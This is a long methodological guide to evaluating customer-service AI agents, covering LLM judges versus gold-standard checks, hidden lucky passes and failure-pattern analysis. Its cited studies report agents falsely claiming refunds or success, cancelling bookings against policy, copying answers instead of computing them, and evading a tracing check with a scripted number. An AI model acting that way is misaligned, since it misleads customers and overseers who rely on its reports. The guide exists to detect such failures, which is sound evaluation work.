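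When a team compares two versions of its agent, it is safest to label a random sample of runs from each version and correct each version's pass rate with its own labels. If the team can label only one new batch, it should choose runs from the new version, because the old labels can't show how the judge handles mistakes the old agent never made. Thirty new labels are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely. But if ten of those runs are bad and the judge passes eight of them, the old estimate that it passes 50% of bad runs is in doubt, and the team should label more runs before using the judge's verdicts to claim an improvement.

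## Reading the judge and the gold standard together

Each run of the airline agent now has two verdicts. The gold standard passes 135 of the 200 runs and the judge passes 160. Some of that gap comes from grader errors, and the rest from the two graders measuring different things. The team needs a rule for combining the two verdicts into a score, and a plan for runs where they disagree.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

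Anthropic lists three ways to score a task with several graders: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. A team can also score the task by the gold standard alone and use the judge's comments only to describe what happened, or publish two separate scores.

| Rule | Score on the example suite | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 64% | Whether a failed run had a wrong result, a badly handled conversation or a mistaken judge |
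| The gold standard decides | 67.5% | Runs with the right result in which the agent misled the customer or broke a rule |
| Weighted, half each | 73.8% | Whether any given run had the right result |
| Two scores, reported apart | 67.5% and 80% | How many runs passed both |

The weighted score is the hardest to defend, because good writing can make up for a wrong result. Suppose half the score depends on the database and the other half is awarded in proportion to a judge's rating of the agent's communication, out of five. A customer asks to move to the morning flight. One run books the evening flight instead but explains the change warmly and clearly, so the judge gives it five and it scores 0.5. Another run books the right flight but sends a curt message, so the judge gives it one and it scores 0.6. The two scores are close, although only the second run booked the flight the customer asked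 for.

A new version of an agent can gain in the same way. If a new prompt raises the average communication rating from three to four but cuts the number of correct results from 135 to 110, the overall score rises from 0.64 to 0.68, and the team would release a version that gets 25 more runs wrong. A mixed rule avoids this by giving zero to every run with the wrong result and rating communication only in the others.

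Requiring a run to satisfy both the gold standard and the judge can lower an agent's score a great deal. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three agents four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge each run on six criteria, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and reported prices and dates accurately. A run that passed the gold standard kept its pass only if it met all six. As an agent, GPT-5 lost about 27% of its passes, while Mistral-Large-3 lost 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The ranking on retail tasks also changed. Mistral beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the gold standard alone, but lost by 16% to 27% under the combined rule.

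Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge rejected and confirmed 94–95% of the rejections. Because they read only rejected runs, they couldn't tell how many violations the judge missed, so the true losses could be larger. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped it.

The combined rule has two drawbacks. With six criteria and a 2% chance of a mistake on each, the judge would wrongly fail about 11% of good runs if the mistakes were independent. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the rule also treats every violation as equally serious. An airline might block a release over a false promise about a refund, but not over an unanswered side question.

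The airline agent's results are clearest when reported as three figures: 67.5% of runs reached the right result, 80% satisfied the judge, and 64% did both. The third is necessary because, given only the first two, anywhere from 95 to 135 of the 200 runs could have passed both graders.

### The disagreement table

The graders agree on 161 of the 200 runs, or 80.5%, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.51. The table divides the runs by their two verdicts.

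| Gold standard | Judge | Runs | Likely explanations | What a person should read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | 32 | A confident account of a wrong result; a valid result missing from the gold standard; a harness fault | All of them, first |
| Pass | Fail | 7 | The right result, but a broken rule or a false statement; a judge that was too strict | All of them, second |
| Fail | Fail | 33 | An error by the agent; a broken environment; an unclear instruction | All of them, third, to find causes |
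| Pass | Pass | 128 | A good run; a lucky pass; an error that neither grader looks for | About ten at random, plus passes on tasks the agent rarely solves |

The 32 runs that only the judge passed come first because nearly all of them should contain a grading or harness error. The judge's "Answered" criterion requires the agent to carry out each request or properly refuse it, so the judge should also have failed any run with a wrong result. If the result was right, the error is in the gold standard or the harness.

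Judges are known to make this mistake. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on τ²-bench to see whether they could separate false claims of success from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that contained phrases such as "successfully", whatever the agent had done.

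Sorting the 32 runs by task saves time. If all five runs of a task are in this group, the judge accepted all five results but none matched the gold standard. The gold standard is then the first thing to check, and reading one transcript may settle all five runs. If a task has one such run and four passes, its gold standard accepts at least one correct result, so it is more likely that the agent made an error the judge missed.

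The seven runs that the gold standard passed but the judge failed may include the most serious conduct problems, such as a booking changed without the customer's agreement, or they may all be judge errors. On the 100 labelled runs, the judge wrongly failed 5% of the good ones, and at that rate it would wrongly fail about seven out of 135.

The judge's known errors could also explain the 32 runs. The judge passed half of the bad runs in the labelled set, so if it erred at the same rate here and the gold standard were always right, it would pass about 32 of the 65. If the gold standard had wrongly failed ten of the 65, the expected number would rise only to 37, and chance could easily hide that difference. The counts can't show which grader is wrong, so someone has to read the runs.

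Whenever this reading leads the team to fix a grader, it should regrade the runs from earlier versions of the agent as well.

### Using a judge in place of a gold standard

Live services usually have no gold standard, so many teams use a judge's verdict instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict and a gold standard are interchangeable. Im ran GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task three times in each of four configurations, for a total of 2,160 runs. The main judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and gave one overall verdict, without access to the policy or the gold standard. Im also tried the same judge with the policy in its prompt.

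The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the gold standard on only 56.2%. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%, and the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.07. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the gold standard failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the gold standard passed. A rule requiring both to pass would have differed from the gold standard alone on just those 17 runs.

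Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict or the gold standard. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

They confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a change that it should not have made. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow them to cancel, the agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed all 11 runs, with or without the policy. When Im gave the judge complete transcripts instead of shortened ones, it passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

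Without added safeguards, the agent made a forbidden change in 58 of the 300 airline runs (19.3%). The rate on retail tasks was 0.8%, possibly because few of them required a refusal.

A much simpler check, which needs no language model, caught all 11. It compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one. Its perfect score is partly true by definition, because the 11 include only runs in which the task called for no change and the agent made one. Its other results are more informative. It caught 24 of the 53 runs in which the labellers found the agent's decision about the database wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

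Im then gave complete transcripts of the 120 runs to stronger judges. The first column of figures is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

| Grader | Agreed with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
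| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Gold standard | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the labellers considered fully correct. The policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. Without the policy, it agreed with people about as well as the two-fact check did, and the sample was too small to show which was better.

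These results have several limits:

- The judge that scored all 2,160 runs was a small model, and all three judge models came from OpenAI.
- Im was one of the two labellers, and the other worked at the same company.
- The labellers agreed on only 65% of policy verdicts at first. After they met to settle the criteria and labelled that question again, they agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.31.
- Eleven forbidden changes are few. Missing 6 of 11 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

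The low agreement on policy matters most for claims about policy, where no grader did better than a rule that called every run compliant. The findings about task handling and database changes are firmer because they held when Im used only the labels on which both people had independently agreed.

Im also tested only judges that gave a single overall verdict, so the study doesn't show whether a judge with separate criteria and a list of database changes, like the one for the airline agent, would do better.

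Im suggests using the two-fact check in live services by specifying in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That works for questions about baggage rules, which should never change a booking. It is harder for cancellations because the policy allows some and forbids others, so the airline would need code that checks the fare and the timing to know whether a change was due.

### When the gold standard is wrong

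The gold standard was the most accurate grader in Im's study, but it wrongly failed 11.2% of all runs and wrongly passed 7.0%. The labellers' verdicts imply that about 57% of runs were good, so the gold standard failed roughly one good run in five, and about a quarter of the runs it failed were good. Both shares are rough because they come from 120 labelled runs.

Evaluations of web agents show the same weakness. According to Im, AgentRewardBench compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 web-agent runs with those of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. The rule-based checks under-reported the agents' success.

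Benchmark maintainers can repair many of these faults. *WebArena Verified*, a revision of the widely used web-agent benchmark WebArena, audited all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. It also replaced simple text matching with comparisons that allow for different formats, and it checks the stored data when a task requires changing it. An error rate for a rule-based check therefore applies only to the version of the benchmark on which it was measured.

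A judge can help find gold-standard errors even if its verdicts are unreliable, because it points readers to runs that look successful. But this search can bias the score. If the team corrects the gold standard only where the judge passed a run that the gold standard failed, almost every correction will raise the pass rate. The 7.0% of runs that Im's gold standard wrongly passed would stay uncorrected. Correcting the errors found in the random sample of runs that both graders passed reduces this bias.

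### Passes by luck or without the work

Some runs pass both the judge and the gold standard even though the agent made a lucky guess, skipped a check that happened not to matter, or wrote down an answer it never worked out.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) audited customer-service runs that had passed, checking whether the agent made the lookups that the policy required before each change. A standard agent had skipped at least one required lookup for 25.4% of its changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. For example, an agent might cancel a ticket without looking up the fare. It passes if the fare happens to allow cancellation, but it would also cancel a ticket whose fare forbids it. The rate of skipped lookups depends on the agent and on which lookups count as required. *PolicyGuide* cites an earlier study by Rabinovich and colleagues that found hidden policy violations in 8–17% of changes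 on τ²-bench airline tasks.

A fault in the test can also produce a lucky pass. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. Some of these runs passed by accident.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tests recorded passes more thoroughly. Its researchers ran five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and applied four checks:

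1. Run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output.
2. Trace each value in the answer to a command the agent ran or a source it read.
3. Compare the agent's closing claim with the result of the second grading.
4. Run the task five times and see whether the score stays in one band (pass, partial or fail).

The first and last checks follow fixed rules once a language model has classified the grader's requirements. The second and third also use a model's judgement in some cases, and then they take the majority of three votes.

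Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. Between 18% and 46% of the 50 repeated tasks changed band, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks on one task that asked it to annotate a clinical genetic variant. Grading the output again gave the same result, and the agent's claim of success matched it. But the task required the agent to compute the answer, and it had copied the answer from the prompt. In five further runs, the agent passed three times and failed twice.

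The agents differed greatly in how often they passed with an answer that had no traceable work behind it. The tracing check flagged 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers read every such verdict for two of the agents, including failed runs, and confirmed all 63. However, an agent can usually evade the check by putting a made-up number into a script and printing it. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had previously cleared the check, it flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no source but only 2 of 45 that a program had written out.

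The 22.6% figure does not measure the share of passes that were genuine. It counts ten of the 84 passes as failures of the first check because the researchers couldn't rerun the graders for those tasks. Leaving them out raises the share to 25.7%. The repeat check is also strict. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a task would have mixed results in five runs about 23% of the time, although few people would call its original pass luck.

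The repeat check can also be too lenient, because it measures only whether the repeats agree. One agent's recorded pass cleared all four checks even though all five repeats scored zero. The amount of instability is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 in another.

On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks. Instability was the main cause of failure, with 68 passes changing band. Tracing found fewer problems, partly because many tasks ask for working code and contain few answer values to copy or invent.

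The airline team can use the repeated runs it already has to look for lucky passes. Nine of the 135 runs that passed the gold standard came from tasks the agent solved only once or twice in five attempts, so those are the ones to read first. A short script can search the other passes for changes made without a required lookup and for refund amounts that the agent quoted but no tool returned. Some of those amounts will be correct sums of several fares, so a person should check each one before counting it as an error.

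## Turning failed runs into named failure patterns

Once the airline team has corrected its grading and harness errors, most of the remaining failures are caused by the agent. The team then has to sort them into *failure patterns*, each with one describable cause that recurs across tasks.

### One symptom, several causes

The gold standard reports a symptom, such as "no refund recorded". These three invented runs from the example suite all end with that mismatch:

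| Request | What happened | Cause | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a refundable ticket | The agent looked up the fare, promised $240 and ended the conversation without calling the refund tool | It confirmed an action it had not taken | Block the confirmation until the tool call succeeds |
| Refund a duplicate bag fee | The agent gave the refund tool a booking number instead of a payment number, got an error, and said the refund was on its way | It used the wrong identifier | Name the right identifier in the tool's description and error message |
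| Refund a flight that the airline cancelled | The agent saw a non-refundable fare and refused, although the policy refunds any flight the airline cancels | It missed an exception | Put the exception next to the fare rule |

If the team grouped failures by the grader's message, all three would be in one group, and any single fix would leave at least one of them failing. A better test of a group is whether one change could fix every run in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends categories that separate failures needing different measurement or investigation.

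Some judgement is still necessary. The false assurance in the second run resembles the one in the first, and a rule against unconfirmed promises would prevent both. But the second customer still wouldn't get a refund, because the agent would still be using the wrong number.

Sometimes a failed run isn't the agent's fault. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorted failed τ²-bench runs into 16 main causes, which include errors by the simulated customer and faults in the test environment. The airline team's list needs categories for both.

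### Finding patterns by hand

Practitioners call this work *error analysis*. skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for AI assistants, describes five steps:

1. Collect about 100 complete transcripts, including tool calls and their results.
2. Read each one, decide whether it passed, and note what went wrong.
3. Group similar notes into categories.
4. Label every transcript again with those categories.
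5. Calculate how common each category is, which needs some statistical care.

In the example suite, 72 runs received a fail from at least one grader. Adding 28 of the 128 runs that both graders passed brings the sample to 100. This sample is good for finding failure patterns but not for measuring how common they are, because it contains a much higher share of failures than the full suite.

It is also better to read one failed run from each of the 22 tasks that have any before reading the rest. Six tasks account for 30 of the 65 runs that failed the gold standard, and someone who reads those tasks first may see the same few faults repeatedly and conclude that there is nothing new to find.

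A note on a failed run should be specific enough that another person could find the error. "Bad tool use" is too vague, but "step 9: gave the refund tool the booking number, then ignored the error" is fine. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built failure categories from notes like this on failed runs in several fields. For each failure, annotators recorded the step number, a short description close to the transcript, and a reason.

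The note on each failed run should describe the first error that the agent never recovered from, which Barke and colleagues call the *critical failure*. The usual advice is to note the first thing that went wrong, since later errors often follow from it, but Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing with Insights* that this can give too much weight to minor errors the agent later corrected.

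In customer service the two are often the same. Barke and colleagues found 52 failures in 39 failed τ-bench runs, or about 1.3 per run. They found 295 failures, or about 6.7 per run, in 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that works on the web and with files.

When a transcript contains many errors, it can help to read it backwards. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) started from the failing test output, found the step that produced the error, and asked which earlier decision had led to that step. They kept tracing back until the preceding steps contained no error. Two annotators working independently on the same 15% of transcripts agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. If a refund is missing, a reader would start from the unchanged database, look for the refund call, and work back from there.

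**Grouping and relabelling.** Each category needs a written definition that covers borderline cases. A second round of labelling matters because the earliest notes were written before most of the categories existed. Barke and colleagues stopped changing their definitions before they went back over the transcripts they had already labelled.

The rule for when to stop reviewing transcripts comes from *grounded theory*, a method social scientists use to build categories from data. Researchers stop at *saturation*, when new material no longer adds a category. skills.sh puts saturation at roughly 100 transcripts, depending on the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number, and that no controlled result shows the procedure improves an agent. It still recommends the procedure because other people can check how each category arose.

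An error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent transcripts. The chance is higher if many of the transcripts come from repeated runs of the same tasks. Saturation is therefore weak evidence against rare errors, including expensive ones such as charging the wrong customer.

Reading the transcripts also takes time. Barke and colleagues spent an average of 20 minutes on each τ-bench transcript. At that rate, 100 transcripts would take about 33 hours. Their annotators marked every failure, so writing a single note per transcript should take less time.

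### Starting from a ready-made list

In *Automating Error Analysis*, which covers a session by Shreya Shankar, Husain (2026) recommends building the list of failure categories from human review. He advises against taking categories from a published list or asking a language model to invent them, although either could save much of the work, and he calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. Someone who starts with a list tends to look for what is on it, and a broad label such as "tool misuse" can make a failure seem explained when nobody has found the cause.

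The evidence for this advice is mostly experience. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project that started with a list of failures for experimental agent runs, but the list lacked the failures that were most common in the project's transcripts. A third version, based on labelling those transcripts, separated the failures along more dimensions. Public lists already had categories related to the missing ones, so consulting one would also have helped.

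Three published taxonomies, MAST, *TRAIL* and *AgentRx* (the newest), show how much such lists differ. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST, a list for systems of cooperating agents, came from hand coding more than 150 transcripts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the full collection at over 1,600 transcripts. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 841 errors in the work of research and software-repair agents.

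| Taxonomy | Transcripts | Categories | What people label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,600+, from multi-agent systems | 14 | Failures of system design, coordination and verification |
| TRAIL | 148, from single agents and multi-agent systems | 20 | Every error in reasoning, planning or execution |
| AgentRx | 170, from 11 settings | 9 | The one error from which the agent never recovered |

For *AgentRx*, three annotators labelled the same 30 transcripts with a high average pairwise kappa of 0.89, but the transcripts came from the same three fields used to develop the categories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts found it easier to agree on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts a report, than on failures in the agent's reasoning about its work. An airline team should likewise prefer a category such as "changed a booking without looking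 up the fare" to "didn't understand the request".

A team can compare how different systems fail only if the failures are sorted into the same categories. Under the *AgentRx* categories, missing information from the user accounts for 33.3% of the critical failures on τ-bench but none of those by Magentic-One. Misread tool output accounts for 20.5% on τ-bench and 34.1% for Magentic-One.

Even a broad list of failure patterns has gaps. When Barke and colleagues used their method to label 1,022 transcripts from the MAST collection, 7.6% received a label with no MAST equivalent.

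A team should probably build its own list of failure patterns first and then match it to a published one. If a published category has no local match, the team can search its transcripts for examples. It can also report results under both sets of names, so that its engineers get precise causes and outsiders can still compare systems.

### Letting a model propose the patterns

Reading by hand becomes impractical with thousands of transcripts. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, analysed about 3,000 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash operated ordinary software. Their pipeline works as follows:

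1. A language model summarises the agent's behaviour in each transcript, whether the run passed or failed.
2. The pipeline combines the summaries and looks for behaviours that recur, which gave 15 patterns.
3. It matches the transcripts to those patterns.
4. The researchers compare how common each pattern is in passed and failed runs.

Failed runs spent 78% of their steps retrying actions that had not taken effect, compared with 39% for passed runs. The agent checked its own work in 91% of passed runs and 70% of failed ones. Both groups spent much of their effort searching through menus and controls (76% and 67%). The comparison with passed runs is essential because an analyst who read only the failures might have blamed the searching.

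The comparison can't show that retrying causes failure. An agent that is already stuck will keep trying until it runs out of steps, and harder tasks may produce both more retries and more failures. "Retry loop" is also a symptom, much like "no refund recorded". The agent may have clicked in the wrong place, or the software may have responded slowly. A person still has to read some of the runs to find out.

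AutoTraceGT, a system by Lu and colleagues, automates the manual method more closely. One model labels incidents and quotes the evidence, and another groups the labels. A third compares each new group with the existing list and adds, merges or splits categories as needed. The process ends after two consecutive rounds with few additions.

The researchers compared the results with lists experts had made from about 500 transcripts in each of three environments. AutoTraceGT recovered 73–91% of the experts' categories and matched 58–88% of their explanations for individual runs. It also found patterns missing from the experts' lists, such as agents announcing a change of plan but never carrying it out. A language model judged the matches, so these figures depend on how strict its matching was.

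*Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) also begins with individual transcripts. A judge criticises each step and each whole run, and a second stage groups the criticisms into recurring issues. With GPT-5 as the judge, the issues overlapped with all 12 of TRAIL's reasoning and planning categories.

The match was much weaker for individual transcripts. GPT-5 scored 0.459 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and random guesses that match the true frequencies score 0.288. Macro-F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are flagged, and weights every category equally. A system can therefore produce a sensible list of problems but often attach them to the wrong runs.

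The diagnoses also depended on the judge. For the same agent behaviour, GPT-5 tended to report specific errors in logic and verification, while a smaller open model reported broader problems such as redundant searches. If two versions of an agent get different lists of issues, the team should first check that the same judge and prompt produced both lists.

Yehudai and colleagues report a problem with the part of their method that generates success criteria from the customer's request alone. In many customer-service tasks the agent should refuse that request, so the criteria reward the wrong action, which matters especially for an airline. The method's scores also poorly predicted which airline runs had passed (0.41 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). A model that looks for failures needs the airline's policy, or it may list correct refusals as errors.

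In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method can find a pattern that definitely exists, which none of the comparisons above does. They used exam questions labelled by topic, so they could identify topics on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then tried four methods of describing those topics from the questions and the model's errors.

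When a model was given all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common, it sometimes came close to recovering the known patterns. A published method that first clustered similar questions did not come close. Adding the correctly answered questions for contrast usually made the simpler method worse, which is surprising given how useful passed runs were in *Gym-Anything*. The cause of an agent's failure is much harder to see than an exam topic, though newer models may do better. Still, if an automatic method doesn't report a pattern, that is poor evidence that the pattern is absent.

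### Locating the decisive error

To name the cause of a failure, someone has to find where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. In the example suite's duplicate bag fee run, the decisive error is the call with the booking number. The false assurance that followed is not decisive, because correcting it alone would not have produced a refund.

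The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic methods in 2025 correctly named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Labelling was also hard for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

Models have improved since then, but they still miss the exact step in most long transcripts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by prompting them directly. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures with much longer transcripts and introduced RCTA, a method for diagnosing them.

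| Transcripts | Typical length | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 steps | Five 2026 models, direct prompt | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long | 29 steps | The same | 25–39% |
| τ-bench, retail | 36 steps | GPT-5 with rule checks (*AgentRx*) | 42.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 selected | about as long | GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 with RCTA | 30.0% or 31.5% |

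The rows are not strictly comparable because the tests define the target step differently. *AgentRx* defines it as the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Barke and colleagues give a Who&When example in which the agent recovered from the labelled mistake and failed because of a later one. The samples can also be small. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply only 28 long transcripts, so their best result of 39% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%.

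The errors in LongRCA Bench are hard to find partly because many steps follow them, at least 48 in half of the runs. In one travel-planning run, the agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. It then checked the plan repeatedly and corrected a different part of the budget, but never caught the wrong hotel price.

RCTA first summarises sections of the transcript and picks out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instructions, to check whether each error began there or earlier. With the same model, the best of five existing methods found the exact step 13.2% of the time. RCTA came within five steps of the right one 37.4% of the time.

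People also disagree about which step to label in these long runs. Two annotators labelling the same LongRCA Bench transcript chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. A model that finds 30% of the steps is therefore closer to a single human reader's accuracy than it may appear. In *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of 204 computer-use runs, most of which had a limit of 50 steps. Length may explain some of that difference, but the tasks and annotators also differed.

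Models diagnose failed runs better when code has already done some of the checking. *AgentRx* derives rules from the tool definitions, the policy and the transcript so far, then lists every violation for the judge. On τ-bench, this raised GPT-5's accuracy in identifying the exact step where a run failed from 29.9% to 42.7%. The cheaper version cost $0.18 per transcript, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

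But the judge can blame a real violation that didn't cause the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request. The rule checks flagged the block, so the judge named the filter as the cause instead of the earlier mistake.

A more direct way to find the decisive step is to restart the run from different points and estimate the chance of success from each. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did this for 47 failed runs by coding agents. The decisive step came 28% of the way through the median run, and in four runs the agent had lost the task within the first five steps. A human annotator who read the 47 transcripts found no mistake in seven of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 found none in eleven.

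The airline team could do the same with a simulated database. Suppose eight of ten continuations succeed from just before a suspect step, but only one of ten succeeds from just after it. That would be much better evidence that the step caused the failure than anyone's reading of the transcript. But this test takes 20 extra runs for one failure, so it makes sense only when the failure is costly or the fix would be expensive.

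A model's internal activity may contain more information about an error than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models to find the failing step. For one Qwen model, the classifier found 47.6% of the failing steps in short transcripts, while the best prompt found 14.3%. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled failures. Teams that rent a model without access to its internal activity can't use this approach.

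### Dividing the work between models and people

Models are much better at recognising a pattern that people have already defined than at deciding why a run failed. For *CooperBench* (2026), people defined the ways coding agents fail to cooperate, and a model then applied those definitions. Human experts independently labelled 50 transcripts and agreed with the model on 48. On τ-bench, the *AgentRx* judge chose the correct root cause from nine options only 47% of the time. Finding a root cause requires the model to choose among several plausible explanations instead of matching evidence to a written description.

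When models name failures freely, someone has to merge the overlapping names later. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) examined 36,884 failure labels and found 999 different titles, many with overlapping meanings. A model can propose which titles to merge, but a person should decide, because failures with similar titles may need different fixes.

*CUEing User Simulators* describes a workable way to divide this task between a model and researchers. GPT-5.6 Terra received 100 failed transcripts, along with the task instructions and success criteria, and proposed a main cause for each failure. The researchers reviewed the results and revised the list of causes, then repeated the process with two more batches of 100. After the third batch, they finalised the definitions and used them to label the remaining failures.

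The airline team has few enough failures to read them all, so people should write the first notes and definitions. A model can still speed up the reading. Husain describes a tool that updates the list of patterns as a person makes notes, checks earlier transcripts for each new pattern, and suggests which ones to read next. Once the definitions are stable, a model can apply them to later rounds if the team has checked the model's labels against human labels.

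A person should also decide whether the agent caused a failure. Missing information from the user was the most common cause in the *AgentRx* set of τ-bench failures, accounting for 13 of 39 cases, but the judge identified none of them correctly in three attempts. Some of these failures may come from the underspecified instructions that Cuadron and colleagues found in τ-bench. A team that relied on the judge's labels could waste time changing its agent when it should be rewriting the test.

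## Testing whether a failure pattern is real and how common it is

The airline team has now read all 65 runs that failed the gold standard and assigned each one a cause.

| Cause | Failed runs | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellation: the agent cancels a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel | 25 | 5 |
| Unfinished change: the agent agrees a change with the customer but stops before the final write to the database | 18 | 13 |
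| Broken test | 5 | 1 |
| Mixed causes, none of them common | 17 | Up to 16 |

The team can learn nothing about the agent from the five runs of the broken test. Without that task, the pass rate is 135 of 195 runs, or 69.2%, and 60 failures remain.

### Counting runs or counting tasks

Forbidden cancellations cause the most failed runs, but unfinished changes affect more than twice as many tasks. Both counts depend partly on how the team built the suite. The agent never passes the five cancellation tasks, so each of them adds a failure in every round. If the team had written two such tasks instead of five, the same agent would have produced only ten forbidden cancellations.

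The number of affected tasks depends on how many rounds the team runs, because each extra round gives an occasional error another chance to appear in a new task. A single round would contain five forbidden cancellations and, on average, 3.6 unfinished changes, so forbidden cancellations would probably affect more runs and more tasks. A useful report therefore gives the number of affected runs, affected tasks and rounds, for example "18 of 195 runs, in 13 of 39 tasks, over five rounds".

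Neither rate is precise if the 39 tasks are treated as a sample of similar requests. Forbidden cancellations occur in 12.8% of runs, give or take 10.6 points, and unfinished changes occur in 9.2%, give or take 4.7 points. The 4.7-point margin assumes that, of the 13 tasks with unfinished changes, nine had one such run, three had two and one had three. The difference between the rates is 3.6 points, give or take 12.6, so another set of 39 tasks could easily reverse their order.

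### What a task's success count suggests

If an agent fails a task in every run, it may lack an ability, it may be misreading the policy, or the test may be broken. Rerunning the reference solution can expose some broken tests. Transcripts help distinguish the other two causes, because an agent that misreads the policy usually makes the same wrong decision in all five runs, while an agent that lacks an ability may fail in a different way each time.

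Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken if strong models never pass it in many attempts, such as 100. Five failures are much weaker evidence that a task is broken. In the example suite, only one of the six tasks with no passes has a broken test.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All the agents failed the same 55 tasks, 12 of which needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but usually put the fix in the wrong part of the program. In one task, the resolution of a saved figure doubled each time a user reopened it on certain screens. The agent changed four display files to prevent the doubling, while the benchmark's three-line solution reset the value before saving.

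Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents reason poorly about how the parts of a program fit together. They may be right, but audits have found many faulty tests among the tasks that strong agents fail on this benchmark. In one of the 12, the agent appears to have applied the fix suggested in the problem report, while the stored solution was a redesign. An unclear instruction could explain that failure just as well.

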